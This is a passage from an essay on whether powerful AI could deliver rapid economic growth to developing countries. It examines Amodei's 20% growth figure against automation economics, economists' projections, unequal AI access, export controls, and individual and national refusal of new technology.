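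To see how this could happen, suppose a company needs 500 people to sew shirts. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) uses illustrative wages of $65,000 a year in Seattle and $2,000 in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi. The company would pay $32.5 million a year in wages in Seattle. In Lilongwe it would pay $1 million, plus, say, $300,000 for shipping and delays. So it builds the factory in Lilongwe and hires people who used to earn less on farms. Some of them learn enough to start their own firms, and the country uses its export earnings to buy more machines. This is roughly how the East Asian exporters began.

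Now suppose a robot can replace one worker for $50,000 a year. The company would use robots in Seattle, but its Malawian workers would still be far cheaper. Once the robot costs less than $2,600 a year, making shirts in Seattle is cheaper than importing them from Malawi. The company could put its robots in Lilongwe, but low wages would no longer be a reason to, and it would face higher interest rates and more power cuts there.

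If the robot's cost halved every three years, it would take about thirteen years to fall that far, longer than Amodei's five to ten, so the objection might not apply fully within his period. But companies expect a factory to last for decades, so they may stop building in Malawi well before the robots become cheap enough. If the cost halved every year, it would fall that far in little more than four years.

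In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) fear that AI could reverse the gains developing countries have made from half a century of trade. They expect AI to reduce demand for natural resources as well as labor, which would hurt both mineral exporters and shirt makers, and to concentrate profits in a few companies based mainly in rich countries. Coefficient Giving disagrees about resources, because building so many machines will require mined materials. It expects demand for minerals and energy to rise, but doubts that this will be enough to close the gap.

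Factory work was becoming a weaker route out of poverty even before modern AI. Dani Rodrik showed in 2016 that industry's share of jobs now peaks at much lower incomes than it did in Europe, a pattern he called premature deindustrialization. He later found, with Xinshen Diao, Mia Ellis and Margaret McMillan, that the most productive manufacturers in Ethiopia and Tanzania were hiring few people, partly because the machines they imported were designed for countries with high wages.

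The objection is much weaker if AI can do office work long before robots can do physical work. Coefficient Giving concedes that poor countries, with their many young workers, could then specialize in making things by hand. They would also have cheap expert advice on how to do it. Amodei's definition of powerful AI only requires it to do what a person can do through a computer, so such a period is quite possible.

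### Amodei's reply

Amodei told Patel that philanthropy would play some part, but that growth is stronger when it comes from within a country. He suggested building data centers in Africa, provided China doesn't own them, and starting AI-driven drug companies in the developing world. He also said that while AI still needs people to supervise it, some of those people should be in the developing world.

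The data centers would bring in money but few jobs, since a large site employs at most a few hundred people once it is built. Schindler and colleagues list recent commitments in Africa by Microsoft, Nvidia, Huawei, Tencent and others, totaling a little over $4 billion. That is about 0.2% of one year's output in sub-Saharan Africa, and some of the money is for Egypt and Morocco, which are outside the region. Ten points of growth would mean around $200 billion of extra output in the first year. A gigawatt of AI computing rents for roughly $10 billion a year, so data centers alone would have to add about 20 gigawatts, fifty times the region's present capacity.

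Drug companies are unlikely to do much better. India is one of the world's major producers of medicines, but the industry makes up less than 2% of its economy. A second industry of the same size would add only a few months of the growth Amodei has in mind.

Supervising AI is the most promising of the three, because a supervisor in Nairobi could do the same work as one in Seattle for less pay. The obvious comparison is India's software and outsourcing industry, which employs more than five million people, under 1% of the country's workforce, and produces about 7% of the country's output. Building another industry that size in ten years would add about 0.7 points a year to India's growth. But AI is also likely to take over much of the existing industry's work, and it needs fewer supervisors as it improves. Amodei suggested these jobs only for the transition.

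### Why growth could exceed 20%

If machines can replace workers, though, growth could also go well above 20%. Coefficient Giving explains why with a standard model in which machines do a share *f* of all tasks and people do the rest:

Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1−f))^(1−f)

Y is output, K is the stock of machines and L is the number of workers. If machines do 40% of tasks, doubling their number raises output by only 32% (2^0.4 = 1.32), because the number of workers stays the same. If machines do all tasks, doubling their number doubles output, and the extra output can be used to build still more machines.

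Growth then equals the share of output a country invests, times the yearly output of each dollar of machines, minus the share of machines that wear out each year. Suppose a country invests 30% of its output and 6% of its machines wear out each year. If each dollar of machines produces 80 cents a year, the economy grows 18% a year (0.30 × 0.80 − 0.06). If it produces 33 cents, closer to what capital yields now, the economy grows only about 4%. Full automation therefore leads to rapid growth only if the machines are cheap relative to what they produce.

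Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the case for such growth in 2023. They argued that AI workers can be copied, so the workforce, including researchers, could grow as fast as people can build computers. They thought most of the nine counterarguments they considered were unlikely to be decisive, but they still worried about regulation and physical bottlenecks. They concluded that growth about ten times today's rate was plausible if AI could replace most human labor, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. On this view, Matthew Barnett had good reason to call Amodei's figures tame.

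But poor countries may get the machines later than rich ones. Coefficient Giving expects companies to automate first where wages are high, loans are cheap and power is reliable. In its main scenario, full automation brings growth of 18% a year, and poor countries follow the same path as rich ones ten years later. After 25 years, their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. They eventually grow at close to Amodei's rate, but too late for his timetable. The ten-year lag is a guess based on history. Poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones, but they have been much slower to use new technologies intensively.

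It also matters who owns the machines. Trammell and Patel point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that when there are more hammers than hands to use them, hammers lose value and hands become more valuable. That is why workers have usually gained when the rich invested more. Robots can work without the hands, so workers may not gain from investment in them. If a foreign company's robot factory added $100 million a year to Malawi's GDP, but the company spent $10 million on local wages and taxes and its owners took the rest abroad, Malawians' income would rise by only $10 million. Since Amodei stated his target in GDP, a country could meet it while most of its people stayed poor, unless the government taxed the machines or owned a share of them.

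### What economists project

Economists' estimates of AI's effect on poor countries are far smaller. In the IMF paper *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues assume that generative AI raises US productivity by a total of either 1.5% or 4.3% over ten years. They scale this for other countries according to how many jobs AI can affect and how ready each country is to use it. Schindler and colleagues start from what current AI can do and find that it hardly affects 77% of jobs in sub-Saharan Africa, because so many of them are physical.

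| Projection | AI it assumes | Extra output after ten years | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schindler and colleagues, current conditions (sub-Saharan Africa) | Today's AI, used as little as now | 0.4% | 0.04 points |
| Cerutti and colleagues, low case (low-income countries) | Generative AI with small benefits | 0.9% | 0.09 points |
| Cerutti and colleagues, high case (low-income countries) | Generative AI with larger benefits | 2.7% | 0.27 points |
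| Schindler and colleagues, high adoption (sub-Saharan Africa) | AI that spreads faster and helps farmers | 4% | 0.4 points |
| Amodei, technology half only | Powerful AI | 159% | 10 points |

The World Trade Organization is more optimistic. It projects that AI will raise world output by 12 to 13% by 2040, according to Entrepreneur India's *AI and the Global Economy* (2025). That is still only about 0.8 percentage points a year over fifteen years, and the projection includes rich countries.

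These projections don't refute Amodei, because they all assume less capable AI than he does. An economist who expects AI to help with some office tasks will project little growth in a country where most people farm. The differences between countries may be more informative. In Cerutti and colleagues' high case, US output rises by 5.4%, twice the gain in low-income countries. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), an OECD paper, also warns that poorer countries may benefit less, because they have few of the knowledge-intensive services where AI helps most.

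If that two-to-one ratio also held for powerful AI, ten extra points of growth in poor countries would mean about twenty in the United States. In Delhi, Amodei wondered only whether rich countries might reach 10% growth. That is roughly eight points more than they have now, and it would give poor countries about four extra points. The ratio could improve if AI learned to do farm and factory work in addition to office work, but those abilities would also make cheap labor less valuable.

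## Unequal access and the opt-out problem

Even if AI could bring 20% growth to the developing world, some people might miss out because they can't get the technology or because they refuse it. Amodei worries about both. He thinks AI companies and rich governments have a duty to help people who lack access, but he doesn't think anyone should force AI on people who reject it.

### Getting the benefits to poor countries

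Amodei wrote that if AI enriched wealthy countries and did little for poor ones, it would be a "terrible moral failure". He was most optimistic about medicine, guessing that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. He hoped the developing world would by then be healthier than rich countries are today. One reason for optimism is that some new treatments will be easier to deliver. A single-dose malaria vaccine, for example, needs far less organization than a drug people must take each time they fall ill.

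HIV drugs spread much more slowly than that. From 1996, combinations of antiretroviral drugs made HIV a manageable illness in rich countries. Seven years later, the World Health Organization estimated that only about 2% of the people who needed them in sub-Saharan Africa were getting them. Indian manufacturers could already sell a year's treatment for a few hundred dollars, compared with more than $10,000 in the West. Once donors started paying, coverage rose to 17% within two years, but the region still took roughly twenty years to treat half of its people with HIV. Amodei's guess would require new medicines to spread at least twice as fast. Much of the delay came from high prices and a lack of money, which better science alone wouldn't have fixed. Amodei agrees that his goal would take a huge effort from charities and governments.

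Amodei is more optimistic about inequality within rich countries. Markets there usually bring down the price of new technology, and voters can demand that capable governments provide treatments that plainly improve their lives. He treats wealth inequality as a separate and harder problem.

By February 2026 Amodei had become more confident about growth in general. He told Patel that with powerful AI, growth would "come very easily", while distributing wealth and political freedom would be hard. If growth is easy for the world but its benefits are hard to distribute, then 20% growth in Africa would be hard to achieve.

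### Who uses AI now

Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who use generative AI (tools such as chatbots that produce text or images). The table uses figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026), and second-quarter results from a Chinese-language report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap | Ratio |
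|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between North and South has grown in percentage points, which Microsoft calls a widening divide. The ratio has hardly changed, because use has grown by about 15% in the South and 17% in the North. If the South keeps adding 0.8 points a quarter, it will reach the North's present level in about four years.

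AI use in the poorest places is much lower than the averages. An earlier Microsoft report found that fewer than 10% of people used AI in some of the least developed countries, and that nearly four billion people lacked basics such as electricity or an internet connection. People in Malawi and Laos use AI less than their incomes and internet access would predict, probably because chatbots work less well in the languages most of them speak.

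Anthropic publishes similar data about its model, Claude, in its Economic Index. In September 2025, it found that people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected from their share of the world's working-age population. Nigerians used it a fifth as much as expected, so the average Singaporean used it 23 times as much as the average Nigerian.

In January 2026, Anthropic wrote that GDP per head explained these differences well. It estimated that a country with 1% higher GDP per head has about 0.7% more Claude use per person. On that estimate, Americans, with 37.5 times the income of people in sub-Saharan Africa, would use Claude about thirteen times as much. This is discouraging if poor countries need AI to grow and need growth to afford AI. But *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (Strauss, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the relationship does not hold among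 middle-income countries. This suggests that a country like India or Indonesia doesn't have to become rich before its people use AI widely.

The January report also found "no evidence that low use countries are catching up" or that heavy users were pulling away, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide*. Two months later, Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) showed that use had become slightly more concentrated, with the top 20 countries' share, adjusted for population, rising from 45% to 48%.

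Computing capacity is distributed far more unequally than AI use. The World Bank reported in 2025 that high-income countries had 77% of the world's capacity in data centers that rent space to other companies. Low-income countries, with about 8% of the world's people, had less than 0.1%. A teacher in Malawi can use a chatbot that runs in Virginia, but her access depends on the US government.

### The June 2026 shutdown

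On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic decided that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government had not asked for this. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and that Anthropic would begin restoring access the next day (notice quoted in Willison, 2026).

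The order therefore cut off users in developing countries for almost three weeks, but Americans lost access to the models too. It did not cover Anthropic's weaker models, and other companies' products were still available, so it can hardly have affected any country's growth.

The order matters more as a precedent. It made no exception for democracies or allies, so it applied equally to a nurse in Ghana and an officer in the Chinese army. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide to the order by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality. A company with such checks could obey the next order by cutting off only foreigners, and Americans would have much less reason to complain. A foreign government that relied on an American model to run its tax office or hospitals would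 have to plan for losing access.

### Countries that decline the offer

Amodei wants to attach conditions to some of AI's benefits. In his 2024 essay, he proposes that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority, and offer AI's benefits to other countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. He compares this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that shared civilian nuclear technology to discourage other countries from building nuclear weapons. In June 2026 he wrote that the coalition should make membership as attractive as possible, "and the costs of remaining outside it clear". Members would keep authority over their own affairs, and less democratic countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards, which include not using AI for mass repression.

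This is hard to reconcile with his view that leaving poor countries behind would be a moral failure. A farmer in a dictatorship has no say in whether the government accepts the offer, but Amodei writes in his 2024 essay of promises owed to "every human being on earth".

Amodei's best answer is to treat medicines and computing differently. He suggested to Patel that democracies could sell cures to authoritarian countries but withhold chips and data centers. He said he was worried about governments and that people everywhere should benefit. A country that declined the offer would then still get the medicines. But even ending malaria would probably contribute only a small part of the 20% growth. Much of the rest would depend on computing that the country couldn't build and would have to rent from abroad, if any provider were willing.

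Neutral countries are in a less certain position. In one passage of the June essay, the coalition denies chips to "adversaries", but in another it denies the AI supply chain to everyone outside. Most African countries are neither members of such a coalition nor its adversaries. If only adversaries lose access, these countries can keep buying chips from America and networks from China. If all outsiders lose access, they have to choose a side first. Amodei's condition for data centers in Africa, that China must not own them, suggests he means the milder version, since it excludes certain owners but lets any African country host them. Even that could hurt a country whose only offer comes from Huawei.

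Amodei has a serious reason for attaching conditions, since a dictator could use the same chips to spy on the people they were meant to help. Patel replied that Western countries chose to trade with China from the 1970s even though it was authoritarian, and that a billion people became much better off as a result. China, the best example of the growth Amodei hopes for, would not have qualified for his coalition.

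Conditions can also drive countries away. Mowshowitz points out that the coalition's targets would respond once they learned of the plan. China could offer its own AI without asking for democratic reforms. Something similar happened with Egypt's Aswan High Dam. The United States withdrew its offer to help pay for the dam in 1956, and the Soviet Union later financed it.

### The opt-out loop

People could also fall behind by choice. Suppose two neighbours have to make decisions about medicines, debts and crops. One asks an AI for advice, makes better decisions, earns more and comes to rely on the AI for the next choice. The other, who already tends to choose badly, distrusts AI, keeps wrongly deciding not to use it, and falls further behind. Amodei fears that this could go on until the people who refuse form a "dystopian underclass".

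Amodei doesn't think it's ethical to coerce people who opt out of AI's benefits. He suggests improving people's understanding of science, perhaps with AI's help, and he expects the problem to fade. He writes that opponents of technology have usually been "more bark than bite", because most people complain about new technology and then adopt it.

The opt-out loop occurs only if AI would help the people who refuse it. In the Kenyan trial, the weaker business owners did worse with an AI adviser, so they would have been better off refusing it. Better models may have changed that, but a struggling shopkeeper can't easily tell whether they have.

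Across countries, the people who most need AI's help may be less likely to refuse it. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. The survey was online, though, so it missed many of the poorest people. The pattern was less clear in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries. About half of Americans and Brazilians were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, but only 16% of South Koreans were.

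Pew also found that just 12% of Kenyans and 14% of Indians had heard a lot about AI, compared with about half of Americans. Most people in poor countries have barely encountered AI, let alone refused it. Within countries, people with more education tended to be more excited about AI, which is closer to the pattern Amodei fears.

Refusal of a technology doesn't always fade. The share of American children starting school with an exemption from a required vaccine rose from 2.5% in 2019–20 to 3.6% in 2024–25, and in 2025 the country had more measles cases than in any year since 1992. But more than 96% of these children had no exemption, so Amodei is right that most people eventually accept such technology.

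People can also have good reasons for distrust. In 1996 Pfizer tested an experimental antibiotic on children in Kano, Nigeria, during a meningitis epidemic. Eleven of the 200 children died, and families said nobody had told them it was an experiment. In 2003 Kano's leaders suspended polio vaccination over rumors that the vaccine made girls infertile. The rumors were false, but the Pfizer trial had given people some reason to suspect foreign medicine. Polio then spread from Nigeria to about twenty countries. Vaccination resumed in 2004 with vaccine from Indonesia, a mainly Muslim country that Kano's leaders trusted, and in 2020 Africa was declared free of wild polio. The refusal ended, as Amodei would expect, but a trusted supplier probably contributed more to that than lessons in science would have.

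### When a whole country refuses

Amodei thinks collective decisions are a bigger obstacle than individual ones. He writes that people adopt most medicines and gadgets when they can choose for themselves, while technologies that are really held back, such as nuclear power, usually face political opposition. Italy, for example, closed its last nuclear plants in 1990 after a referendum and has not opened another since. This distinction is a problem for the 20% figure, because half of the growth is supposed to come from political decisions, such as letting AI advise a finance ministry.

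Burkina Faso's rejection of genetically modified mosquitoes in 2025 is an example of collective refusal. Target Malaria, a research group funded largely by the Gates Foundation, was developing the mosquitoes there and released some males in a western village in August. They carried a gene that makes most of their offspring male, and only female mosquitoes bite. Later that month the military government halted the project and ordered the group to destroy its samples. Campaigners had warned of unknown ecological effects and objected to foreigners experimenting on Africans.

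Modified mosquitoes appeal to Amodei because deploying them takes only one or a few central actions, but this also means a government can stop them with one order. Families can't opt out of them as they can with a vaccine, because mosquitoes fly between homes.

The experiment that Burkina Faso halted was an early step towards mosquitoes that could one day suppress malaria, so halting it probably led to few additional deaths in the short run. Refusing a cure would be a terrible mistake in a country where malaria kills roughly 16,000 people a year. But the government was not rejecting modern medicine as a whole, since the country had begun giving children a malaria vaccine in 2024. Caution about releasing a modified species is also reasonable when mosquitoes can cross borders and can't be recalled. The way the government decided is harder to defend, because an unelected military government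 overruled both the national biosafety agency, which had approved the release, and the villagers, whose agreement the researchers had spent years getting.

### Does catching up matter?

Mowshowitz is less worried than Amodei about both inequality and refusal. He thinks growth is nearly certain if people keep control of AI and the resources it makes available, and that only the largest act of self-sabotage in history could prevent it. There would then be far more than everyone needs, and people would go without only if others decided not to share. The main questions would be how the abundance is distributed and how many years it takes to arrive. His example of the two cows suggests he doesn't mind if some regions never catch up with others.

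Amodei would also let individuals refuse. If people turn down improvements because of religion or stubbornness, he thinks that is "unfortunate but it is also their loss", unless they turn out to be right. If a whole nation refused, the rest of the world would eventually have to make a choice, though a less dire one than if that nation were building dangerous AI. He doesn't describe the options, but other countries could leave the nation alone, help its people get the technology privately, or pressure its government.

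Refusal can also harm people other than the refuser. Someone who turns down a measles vaccine can infect a baby too young to have one. Parents also decide for their children. Adults may refuse blood transfusions for themselves, but courts in Britain and the United States have ordered them for children whose parents object on religious grounds. If AI led to a cure for a fatal childhood disease, Mowshowitz's rule for individuals would not settle whether parents could refuse it, and the problem would be far larger if a government refused for its whole country.

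The Covid vaccines support Mowshowitz's point that people can go without something even when there is plenty of it. By the end of 2021 manufacturers had made about 11 billion doses, more than one for every person alive, yet fewer than a tenth of people in low-income countries had received one. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply. But the countries with the most money and power decided who was vaccinated first, which is also a reason to care about relative position.

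AI could make that power more important. Mowshowitz lists only three ways for people to support themselves once AI does most work: owning resources, selling services that customers specifically want from a human, or having society provide for them. Most people in poor countries own little, and few could live by selling personal services to the rich, so many would depend on other people's generosity. They would be safer with something to bargain with. Other people getting richer would not in itself make them worse off, but it would if the rich bought up the land and other resources they rely on.

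The same is true of military power. In his June essay, Amodei wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing an army of Second World War Marines. In Coefficient Giving's main scenario, poor countries automate ten years after rich ones. Their people might be healthier and better fed than ever, yet unable to resist a richer country that wanted their land or minerals.

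Mowshowitz could reply that sharing would become very cheap. If US output per head grew 10% a year for a decade, the country would then produce about $67 trillion a year. Giving $1,000 a year to each of the roughly 1.6 billion people who will live in sub-Saharan Africa by that time would take about 2.4% of that output. But the United States gave only about 0.2% of its national income in foreign aid in 2024 and cut that aid sharply in 2025.
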